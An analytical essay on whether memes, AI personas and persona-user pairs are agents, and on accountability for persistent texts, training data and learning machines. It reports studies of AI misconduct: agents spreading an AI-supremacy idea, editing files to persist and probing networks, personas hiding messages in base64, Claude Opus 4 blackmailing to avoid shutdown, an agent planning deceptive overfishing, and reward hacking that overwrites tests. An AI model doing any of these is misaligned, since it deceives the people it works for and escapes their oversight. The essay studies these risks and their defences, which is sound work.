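The warning in the chain letter has a function in this sense, because it keeps the letter in circulation. But nothing in the letter represents circulation as a goal. The beliefs and goals belong to the readers, who half believe the warning, want to avoid bad luck, and so pass the letter on. The letter therefore doesn't meet List's conditions for an agent.

An agent can work out in advance what would succeed, so someone who wants a chain letter to circulate can switch to email if the post office starts destroying the paper copies. The letter itself can't make that switch. An emailed version may replace the paper one, but only if somebody happens to send it, because selection acts only on versions that already exist.

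Dennett is more permissive about purposes. He will say what an oak tree "wants", and he disagrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan about whether memes can have purposes of their own. He thinks they can, while Millikan saw no reason to think that culture systematically produces purposes other than those of our genes and our minds. One can agree with Dennett and still deny that memes are agents. His approach lets us predict that features that increase copying will become more common in a population of letters, but not that any letter will change what it does to get copied.

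Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, also describe memes as passive replicators. They define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so as to keep itself going, and propose a measure of it:

J(π) = the expected total of V over a period of time

A = |∂J/∂π|

V is the system's distance from breaking down, and π is its rule for choosing actions. Its agency, A, is how much its prospects of survival change when π changes. A chain letter has no such rule to vary. Most current software would score low as well, because its owners can copy, pause or restart it whatever it does. The measure counts only choices that affect survival, so it would miss much of what List means by agency, such as a chess player's choice of moves.

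### The spiral personas

A persona is harder to classify than a chain letter because the model that produces it can keep track of a conversation and carry out plans. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025, arranges the cases she found into a rough life cycle. In April, a user announces that an AI has "awakened". In May, the user introduces the AI to various forums, along with a long manifesto the AI wrote, and calls the two of them a "dyad". By June, they have a project, such as distributing seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights. By July, the AI is writing nearly everything some accounts post. The activity declined in August, about when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that Lopez thinks started most of the cases. She says the timing varied a great deal and that she ordered the stages this way partly to tell the story.

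Some of what Lopez found looks like the work of an agent. Users with very different backgrounds posted about the same themes, and the AI often suggested moving the persona to another company's model. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that most people can't read but software can easily decode. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life.

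She considers the personas as friends, as parasites and as foes, and says they could be more than one of these at once. She also distinguishes parasites that a model produced by accident from parasites that act deliberately. Many cases look deliberate to her, but she thinks the harm most likely emerged mostly without a plan, through humanlike personas that usually weren't malicious. She points out that a biological parasite doesn't need to intend anything either.

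### Training and demand

A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to please people who wanted mystical writing. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* notes that vaguely spiritual writing makes up a fair share of language models' training data, and that some users respond to it very strongly. A developer that trained a model to get approval or keep people talking could therefore produce a mystical chatbot without meaning to. The commenter thinks such a model would quickly learn to write this way in conversations already heading in that direction. Learning to steer a susceptible user towards the subject would be somewhat harder, and changing someone's personality over months to make them susceptible would be beyond the models of the time.

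Lopez's own evidence shows demand for such behaviour. She says that users often wanted to bring it out and then show it off. A few personas rejected the spiral ideas, and these seemed to be repeating their users' opinions. If a persona's convictions change with the user's, they are poor evidence that the persona has a goal of its own.

The first commenter on Lopez's post argued that she had left out what the users believed. One could describe Christianity as an unusual kind of text that makes people gather in large buildings and recruit others, but that would leave out that Christians think it is true. Another reader preferred the description without the beliefs, because claims that AIs are conscious and deserve rights would help a persona spread whether or not they were true. The first replied that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing why people pass them on. This seems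 right, and Dennett's near-tautology raises the same difficulty. Lopez answered that flattery also motivated the users, who felt they had a special part in a new era, and that a willing host can still have a parasite.

The timing gives some support to the explanation from training. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. She suspects that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced spiral personas unprompted. She also notes that users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own private insights, which suggests that the themes often arose independently. These cases fit Sperber's objection better than Dawkins's theory, since the texts may be alike mainly because the same model wrote them. Copying also played some part, since some seeds worked on a later model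 too.

In another small test, she asked several models to translate a message that a persona had written mostly in emoji. Most found a common theme, roughly that minds should be free and need one another, but the models disagreed about nearly everything else because each had to supply much of the meaning.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

*Persona Parasitology* tries to use the comparison with parasites to predict how much harm a persona will do. Its main idea comes from the study of disease. A parasite that depends on a long relationship with its host usually does better if the host stays well, whereas one that can survive outside the host can do more damage and still spread. A persona that someone talks to privately for months should therefore tend to be fairly harmless. One that gets people to post on forums could do more harm, provided they stay well enough to post. Content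 that spreads by getting into the training data of later models could do even more, because its host only has to upload it once. If content spreads from one AI to another, selection doesn't limit the harm to humans.

The post makes four predictions:

- Distinct strains will appear, specialised for different routes of transmission and different kinds of people.
- Features that help content survive the move between models, such as a desire to continue existing, will become more uniform, while decorative ones such as spirals will drift.
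- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones that evade the filters will appear within months.
- Very mild and very harmful cases will both persist, and those in between will become rarer.

The first prediction is the easiest to test. If the personas still had much the same themes and attracted the same sort of user in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that mixed several routes of transmission would also count against the theory. But the post adds that strains might take longer to diverge if few people were affected, so a lack of divergence by then would not necessarily refute the prediction. The fourth prediction is harder to check because most harmless cases go unreported.

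The third has a rival explanation. A user whose posts keep disappearing may think of a better disguise, in which case the change comes from planning rather than selection. *Persona Parasitology* therefore recommends checking whether any evasion looks like the product of reasoning. It also lists other ways the comparison could fail. Texts can combine freely, so strains may not stay distinct. Models can reason about how to spread something, which parasitic flukes cannot do, and companies can replace the models within months.

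### Six agents and a coding task

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested experimentally whether an idea would spread among AI models without people to carry it, which Reddit posts can't show. A mind virus here is an idea or goal that leads an AI agent to pass it on to others. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In the first setting, six AI agents shared a programming project. They could write files, run commands and message one another, and each kept a private memory file. The researchers seeded one agent with instructions to hold a belief and spread it, but let it only send messages. The belief concerned the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans. Each agent had 30 turns.

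To test whether the other agents had adopted the belief, the researchers warned them at the end that their context (the text available to a model) was about to disappear, and gave them one last turn to record what mattered to them. Another language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted only a 3, for clear advocacy of the belief, as infection. This is stricter than counting every agent that discussed the subject. But the agents' standing instructions also told them to note down ideas from teammates, which may have made some entries more likely. A memory file can show that an agent wrote as an advocate, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent would do later.

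In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their programming exercise to design software for translating whale calls. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. In another, agents built on Gemini 3 Flash adopted a message of AI supremacy, altered files so that it would reappear, and probed the network. Only one of 20 such trials got as far as probing the network. Attempts to make the message persist were much more common, as were discussions about converting or "purging" the agents that hadn't joined.

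The harmless ideas spread more widely than the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. When the seeded agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest, adoption was low for every idea. Much of the spread in the first arrangement therefore came from one persistent agent that could message everybody.

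### A chain of brief encounters

The second setting tested whether an idea could survive being passed on repeatedly. An agent carrying the idea met a newcomer, and they exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. Both then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. One of each agent's files held its standing instructions, which the agent could edit and which the software inserted into its prompt whenever it restarted. If the newcomer had taken up the idea, it restarted with only its files and met another newcomer.

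If an infected agent passes the content on with probability p at each meeting, the content tends to multiply when agents meet more than 1/p others. For four viruses that asked the agent to do something specific, such as saving an advertisement or deleting files, the result depended greatly on where the agent had stored the text:

| Where the agent stored the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
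|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Growth requires two meetings per agent at a rate of 55% (1/0.55 is about 1.8) and six at 17%. Agents that had stored the text elsewhere often overlooked or ignored it when they woke.

Beliefs were harder to preserve than actions. One virus began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark about the type of computer they were running on. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. Each agent restated the message in its own words, often in a form that suited the agent better, and the diluted versions spread just as well as the originals. Sperber's account would lead us to expect this. Most of the viruses that kept their content over many meetings included an instruction to copy the text word for word, so agents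 replicated the message instead of reconstructing it.

Susceptibility varied between models, and ability did not fully explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action viruses even when the researchers put them in its own instructions, and it warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding task, was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Idle agents caught the viruses more easily than busy ones, mainly because busy agents failed to pass them on.

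The most effective protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the action viruses completely, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. The researchers then tried for 15 generations to evolve viruses that could get past the warning, but none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond the first newcomer. They tried this only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and admit that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

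### Possibility and frequency

The researchers had bred all these viruses to spread. A language model wrote a set of candidates, the researchers tested them on other agents, and the model rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. The results show that such content can exist, but not how often it would arise or succeed without this help. Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a real but limited threat.

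Their other evidence suggests that spreading is difficult in less favourable conditions. In a small imitation of a social network that they built, the same method produced no successful virus, partly because other posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread only by adding an ordinary malicious program that overwrote the agent's instructions. They also searched a collection of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 accounts, that seemed to promote their own spread. In the most prominent case, most of the activity came from seven accounts that posted at matching intervals. Some other agents reposted as asked, but this stopped soon after the seven accounts did. They searched for explicit requests to share or to change an agent's instructions, so they could have missed subtler content.

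The successful viruses also had a recognisable style, with references to consciousness, continuity, resonance and networks of nodes even when the subject was whales. The researchers noticed the similarity to the personas that Lopez had described. These themes came largely from what language models associate with spreading ideas, rather than from selection. When the researchers asked the model for new candidates that had been through no selection, most of the themes were about as common as in the evolved texts. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the evolved ones, and resonance in 29% and 22%.

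They seem to help a little. Removing them usually made a virus less successful, especially a harmful one, although some viruses spread well without them. This complicates the second prediction in *Persona Parasitology*, that decorative features will drift. If many models associate the same imagery with spreading, the imagery could keep coming back even if nobody copies it and it gives little advantage.

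### Is the idea, the persona or the pair an agent?

The idea is not an agent, whether it is a chain letter or the text of a mind virus. The text may describe a goal and even give instructions for reaching it, as a cookbook does, but it does nothing until a host reads it, and it can't notice that a host has refused and try another approach. The AI agent that reads the text can do both. When such an agent adopts the goal of spreading the message, then finds and tries to persuade another agent, it meets List's conditions, and the goal is then its own, however briefly it lasts.

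A persona can be an agent while a model is running it. It keeps track of what the user has said, expresses aims, and acts by writing or using tools. Whether its aims are real depends on whether they would persist if circumstances changed. If a persona kept looking for ways to get its seeds posted after the user lost interest, that would be good evidence of a goal, but dropping the subject as soon as the user did would look more like a performance. Lopez's cases include both persistent projects and personas that mirrored their users, so they don't support a single answer. A saved persona is only text when no model is running it. A thousand running copies are not one agent either, because what one copy learns doesn't affect what another does.

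A persona and its user together have a better claim to being an agent. They share a record in the chat history, agree on a project, and divide the work, with the AI writing and the human posting. According to Lopez, when moderators removed such posts, new forums were often created for them. If a pair responds to a removal by creating a forum, it is changing its method to pursue the same goal, and we can reasonably treat it as a small group agent. Ludwig would reply that there are only two agents here, or one agent and a tool, but his objection applies equally to a business partnership.

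Solé and colleagues suggest that such pairs might one day become units of selection, with evolution favouring some kinds of pair over others. That would not make the pairs agents, since selection also acts on flukes and chain letters. Solé and colleagues add that stable higher-level individuals need some way to align their members' incentives and suppress conflict between them. A pair may manage this for a few months. The whole population of users and personas is not an agent, even if many of its members want the same thing, because it has no common record and no procedure for deciding on a goal. The infected coding teams came closer to being agents, because their members assigned one another tasks and tried to exclude dissenters. But the teams lasted only 30 turns, and nobody tested whether they would have kept to their new goal if someone had obstructed it.

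## What changes when messages outlast their authors?

Persistence means a message stays available after its author has stopped sending it, changed their mind or ceased to exist. A saved persona, for example, does nothing until somebody loads it into a model, but that can happen long after its author has lost interest. Companies and legal systems depend on persistence. Without files, a company could hardly outlive its founders, and the rule about dangerous premises would have lasted only as long as lawyers remembered it.

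Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant writes a procedure that lets operators skip a pressure check on cold days, and then retires. The operators keep skipping the check, so her message still affects what they do when she is no longer there to explain or withdraw it. A second plant copies the procedure from a shared folder, and people she never met use it with different valves that she never considered. When a pipe bursts, an inspector opens the file and finds her name, the date and her reasons.

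Two of these effects of persistence, the procedure's continuing influence and its wider reach, weaken accountability because the people who follow the procedure didn't write it and the person who could explain it is gone. The third, the record, strengthens accountability because it lets the inspector work out who decided what.

### Writing and forgetting

In conversation, people usually understand a message within seconds of hearing it. Luhmann thought writing changed society by separating utterance from understanding. Writers can't see who is reading or answer questions about what they meant. Readers also find it easier to reject a claim when the person making it isn't present.

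A reader can find a message that nobody meant to send, like the onlooker who mistook a wave at a fly for a goodbye. Esposito imagines a reader who mistakes a shopping list by the Italian poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an interpretation of it.

Luhmann also thought that a society has a memory distinct from the sum of what its members remember. It consists of whatever later communications can take for granted. He considered forgetting the more important part of memory. A court that reconsidered every earlier case before each ruling would never reach a decision, so lawyers cite a few cases and let the rest fall out of use.

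For most of history, people forgot things by default, and keeping a message took effort. Esposito argued in another article, *Algorithmic memory and the right to be forgotten on the web* (2017), that digital storage has reversed this. Keeping everything is now easy, while deleting something requires a decision, and asking for material to be deleted draws attention to it. She suggests that adding material may work better than removing it, since people rarely find a page buried among thousands of others.

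### Coordination through traces

People can also use lasting traces to coordinate with others they never address. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term stigmergy in 1959, while studying how termites rebuild their nests, for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. On the classic account, a termite drops a pellet of soil mixed with saliva, and the smell makes other termites more likely to drop theirs in the same place. The heaps grow into pillars, and termites on neighbouring pillars build towards each other to form an arch. No termite has a plan of the arch. Some later experiments suggest that the curve of the surface matters more than the smell, but on either account each termite responds to work others have already done.

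The contributors to a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, often work in a similar way. One person writes two lines about a bridge. Another notices that the article gives no opening date and adds one, a third marks the date as unsourced, and a fourth, who owns a local history, supplies the reference. They needn't know one another, and the first may have left the site years ago. Unlike a termite nest, a typical wiki stores each edit with the time and the editor's user name or IP address, so anyone who finds a false date can look up which account added it.

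### Do texts act?

François Cooren, who studies communication in organisations, claimed in *Textual Agency* (2004) that texts do things. A sign directs visitors to the reception desk even when the manager who put it up is at home. Contracts, work orders and memos also have effects at times and in places where their authors are absent. Cooren concluded that describing only an organisation's people leaves out part of what makes it work.

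One objection is that making a difference isn't enough for agency, since a wet floor also changes where visitors walk. The sign has no goal, and it would keep pointing to the desk's old location after the company had moved the desk upstairs. Somebody put the sign up, somebody leaves it there, and visitors decide whether to follow it. If we call the sign an agent, we may forget to ask who should have taken it down.

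Cooren is right that we often need the text to explain what happened, but we can say this without calling the text an agent. The engineer's procedure is one cause of the burst pipe, along with the decisions of everyone who followed it. Software makes such decisions less visible. In the mind virus experiments, for example, the software inserted an AI agent's standing instructions into the prompt at every restart, so nobody had to choose to read them again.

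### Sydney after Bing

Sydney was the internal name of a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became famous for seeming very sincere and for its unusual attitude to humans. Within a few weeks, Microsoft changed the service so users could no longer bring out the persona. By then, users had posted their conversations with it, and bloggers and journalists had written about them. These texts entered the training data of later models.

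Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, collected stories to help researchers study what remains of Sydney in those models. They asked each model for a long fairy tale about two animals that was secretly about something else, such as the coexistence of humans and AI. They used six topics and 21 pairs of animals. Each model wrote every story three times, once with no persona, once with the original Bing instructions, and once with only the words "You are Sydney". The collection has 378 texts per model and 4,536 in all, or about six million words. The paper reports 12 models but names only 11. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under the technical identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the list may combine two models in one entry.

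The name alone seems to have brought back at least one of Sydney's habits. The original chatbot often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had chosen a poor setting for how it picked words. Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in stories by large recent models that don't have that setting problem. In one story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two characters each confess their weaknesses in short parallel sentences. When given the full Bing instructions, Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out that it was Claude and then told the story anyway.

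This is thin evidence that a persona can survive in training data. Milička and Bednářová give the repetition as an example and don't count how often it occurs with and without Sydney's name. Language models often use parallel phrases anyway and might use just as many when given an unfamiliar name, so "You are Margaret" would have been a useful comparison. Even if the habit came from Sydney, the models could have learned it from the chatbot's own words or from people imitating them. Milička and Bednářová left the analysis to others, and the corpus should make it fairly easy. It includes versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that could have run the original Sydney, and newer ones trained after the persona became famous.

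### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

Text about AI could affect more than a later model's style. Anthropic found an accidental case while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and described it in the model's system card, a report that accompanies a release. The company had helped publish about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment with a fictional scenario, in which a chicken producer called Jones Foods had influenced a model's training and wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. The transcripts entered Claude Opus 4's training data without the instructions that set up the fiction. When a tester asked "How are you?" in the transcripts' distinctive format, the model wrote a reminder to itself to put Jones Foods' interests first, then replied that it was doing well.

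Anthropic trained the model to answer such prompts as an older model would, which removed most but not all of the behaviour. After some small experiments, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly. But it could no longer rely on tests based on that scenario, because the model had already seen them.

Other researchers have added text to training data on purpose. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by defeating the purpose of a task. They generated one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often does this and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. In their largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from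 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. One smaller model showed no increase, and they couldn't explain why. When they added more realistic training of the kind developers use before release, the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests, almost disappeared.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch so that they could control what the training text included about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developer or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had added documents, about 1% of the training text, that described AIs in situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the others.

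| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions like the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on the unrelated questions, while adding good examples made a large difference. The gap between the first and last models persisted after further training, at 34% against 9% when a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. But after that training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on the ordinary amount, so models don't simply become what their training text describes. The models were also small and answered two-option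 questions, and the researchers could afford to train only one of each kind.

Anthropic's researchers suspect that fiction influenced a much larger model, Claude Opus 4, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that new documents and stories can reduce the blackmail, but not that old stories caused it.

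Descriptions of people in training text can affect a model too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about AI users. The sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed mainly in whether users wanted to help others, exploit others, get ahead fairly or just finish the task. The model trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. When such documents made up 1% of the training text, the model still endorsed their claims about users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text alone. Training on text about misaligned AI didn't have the same effect.

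Kumar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people use AI models, companies and journalists report on that use, and the reports help train the next models. A truthful report about fraudsters could then make a later model suspicious of people who have done nothing wrong. The loop is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength outside the laboratory. The documents in these experiments were numerous, consistent and written for the purpose, while ordinary writing about AI is full of disagreement. The Jones Foods transcripts show that published text can change a later model by accident, but there were 150,000 of them in an unusual format. None of these experiments shows that a single novel or essay makes a noticeable difference.

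### What a record can reveal

Kumar and colleagues also ran a fishing game that shows how useful a record can be. Five AI agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month doubled, up to that limit. Each agent could therefore catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. When the researchers replaced one of the five ordinary agents with one trained on the documents about exploitative users, none of the 15 groups sustained the fish stock for a year.

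In one run, the replacement, called Luke, agreed to the limit of 10 tons, caught 12 the next month and told the others that it hadn't meant to upset the balance. In private notes written before the catch, Luke had proposed taking 12 tons because it could pass off the small excess as a mistake. The other agents saw only the apology, but anyone who could read the notes would have known that Luke had the excuse ready before the catch. Such notes are useful evidence, but only if someone keeps and reads them, and a model's written reasons may not match what produced its behaviour.

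A text that enters training data can go on having effects and reach strangers even though the record that would connect it to those effects is lost. A wiki stores a history of its edits, but a finished model contains no list of the documents that led to a particular answer. Anthropic could trace the Jones Foods fiction because its name and format were memorable. It has no comparable way to find the stories, if there were any, that taught Claude Opus 4 about blackmail.

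### Correcting and erasing

An author who regrets a message can correct it, but the correction has to reach the people who have the original. Scientific journals formally retract unreliable papers but usually leave them online with a notice, which preserves the evidence of what went wrong but also lets people keep using the papers. In a 2021 study of 7,813 retracted papers, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found 13,252 passages that cited one of the papers after its retraction. Only 722 of the passages, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction. Old retracted papers did eventually stop being cited.

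A retraction notice may not work well on a language model either. In *Believe It or Not*, a 2025 paper on how deeply models believe implanted facts, researchers trained models on false documents that carried a clear warning. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but training on them still changed what the models treated as true. The warnings made a clear difference only for outrageous claims. A retraction notice might do better, since it usually explains what was wrong, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model will learn the notice and ignore the retracted paper.

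Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is no longer relevant, even if the newspaper may lawfully keep the page online. The ruling makes a page harder to find without destroying it, much as Esposito recommends. The case also illustrates her warning about drawing attention, since far more people now know about the debts than ever read the notices.

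Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a broader right to have organisations erase their personal data. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. It has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some archives and research. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the request.

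These duties fall on whoever controls the data, so they can work even if the author is unknown or dead. They are less useful against software that no one can alter. They also cover only personal data, so nobody could use Article 17 to remove the Jones Foods fiction, or a seed that contains no information about a real person.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, its developer has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract the data from the model or obtain it through prompts. If a developer processed data unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to erase the data and in some cases the model itself. Developers have a strong reason to look for another remedy, because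 deleting a whole model to remove one person's data is so drastic.

### Can a model unlearn?

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Deleting a file from the training data doesn't do this, because the file's text, like the rest of the data, has already altered the model's parameters. The surest method is to retrain the model without the file. Each of the small models in Tice and colleagues' experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so developers can't retrain a model for every removal request.

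The methods that take less computation adjust the finished model. A developer might train it to give the unwanted text a low probability while checking that it still answers other questions well. The model may then stop repeating the text without having lost it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) by rounding the models' parameters, a routine way to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after rounding.

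Researchers also disagree about what should count as success. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues in its title that the field has confused two tasks, undoing the effect of a particular document and removing a fact from a model. If a hundred other pages mention Costeja González's debts, a model trained without the original notices will still learn about them. Suppressing a behaviour is a third task, and Anthropic's partial remedy for the Jones Foods problem did only that. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still at an early stage, with unsolved problems in defining unlearning, testing it and using it in practice. At present, a developer can often make a model less likely to produce a text, but can't credibly promise that the text's influence has gone unless they retrain the model.

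### Answering for what one can't recall

Suppose the retired engineer now thinks her procedure was a mistake and has told her old employer so. She can't delete the copy at the second plant, and may not know it exists, so it would be unfair to blame her for not deleting it. But she still wrote the procedure, and we can ask whether she was careless at the time. That depends on what she knew and whom she could have expected to use it. She had good reason to expect her own operators to follow it on cold days, and much less reason to expect a plant with different valves to do so.

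She may also acquire new duties. A car maker that can't retrieve every faulty car still has to warn the owners. If the engineer reads about the second plant in a newspaper, she should telephone it. If she doesn't, we can blame her for staying silent, even if her original mistake was innocent. A forum can reasonably ask her to explain what she wrote and what she did once she knew of the danger.

People who write about AI face a less certain version of this problem. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about Hu and colleagues' results, warns that publishing descriptions of dangerous AI behaviour may make later systems more likely to act that way. But a duty to stay silent would make the danger harder to prevent, because other people need the same descriptions to prevent it. The evidence also doesn't support such a duty for an ordinary essay. In Tice and colleagues' experiment,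 extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect, and adding text about well-behaved AI helped more than removing the text about misaligned AI.

The developer who chooses the training data has far more control than any one author, and so bears more of the responsibility. But someone who publishes 150,000 machine-written transcripts can still take a simple precaution. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases. These are unusual sequences of characters that let developers find such text and leave it out, but only if they look for them.

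An author's intentions matter too. Montale wouldn't have been responsible if a critic had misread his shopping list. Someone who writes a spiral seed wants strangers to paste it into their chatbots, and deleting the original post later wouldn't excuse any harm the author could have foreseen. Once an author has died, a forum can question only the people who keep the text available or act on it. If the engineer were dead, the managers of the second plant would still have to explain why they copied her procedure without checking their valves.

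## Who can be held to account when no one person decided?

The Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close them, was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain noticed they were open but didn't regard closing them as his duty. The officer who had to make sure they were shut went to the bridge before anyone had shut them. The captain couldn't see the doors from there, and the company's standing orders let him assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Some of the company's captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers on shore had turned them down.

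Several of these people did something wrong, but no single mistake seems bad enough to match almost two hundred deaths. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about public officials. So many of them contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. On that approach, the assistant boatswain answers for falling asleep, the officer for leaving too early and the managers for refusing the light. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may have had no way of knowing. He also rejected blaming everyone involved, because that can obscure who did the most and who did very little.

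Their shares of the fault still don't seem to add up to the disaster, but it isn't obvious that they should. A driver who looks away from the road for two seconds usually causes no harm, but if a child runs out in that time, the driver can kill the child. The harm is then far greater than the fault, even though only one person was at fault. Bad luck of this kind may explain some of the gap in the ferry case. Organisations add another cause, because each person can rely on a safeguard that somebody else is supposed to provide.

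### When the machine learns

People made the mistakes on the ferry, but Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no one responsible for what it does. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for a machine's behaviour. But if a machine changes its own rules as it runs, neither of them can predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. One of his examples, which Marc Champagne discusses in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its maker may be able to prove that it will eventually perform well, but can't predict what it will do in a given situation.

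Suppose a ferry company installs a system that learns when to close the bow doors, to save time in port. After two safe years, the system leaves them open on one crossing, and nobody can work out why. The maker tested it thoroughly, the company maintained it, and the crew were awake. This case fits the definition of a responsibility gap that List takes from Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap when something that can act in a minimal way does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been.

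List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses the maker or the operator, and the example supports him. The company knew it couldn't predict the system in detail, so it could have known that a crossing might go wrong without foreseeing which one. It still gave the system sole control of a door that kept the sea out, when it could have posted a sailor there or fitted the warning light.

Peter Königs has replied to Matthias along these lines. As Champagne reports it, Königs holds that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the machine was. Gaps in responsibility can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs thinks we needn't worry much about those. Makers would still have a reason to try to be safe, because any who stopped trying would be negligent and could be blamed.

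Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, much as a calamity is, because being able to assign responsibility is good and a gap prevents it. He also thinks Königs asks the impossible of engineers, because nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. In his view, if such a machine murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

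The argument from definitions settles little, since Königs can accept that a gap is regrettable and still think it small. The argument about engineers relies on a kind of autonomy that current systems don't have. Developers can't predict everything a language model will do, but they strongly influence what it tends to do. Anthropic's extra training, for example, made blackmail much rarer in its tests. A developer that could have done something similar but didn't bother still had influence over how its model behaved.

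There may also be more than one kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which means recognising and meeting one's obligations beforehand. With the learning door, we might find nobody to blame even if the company explained itself fully to an inquiry. On the real ferry, active responsibility failed first, because each person left the final check to somebody else. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology. The ferry is evidence for this, since responsibility fell short among its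 crew and managers even though the technology involved was only a pair of steel doors.

### Responsibility without fault

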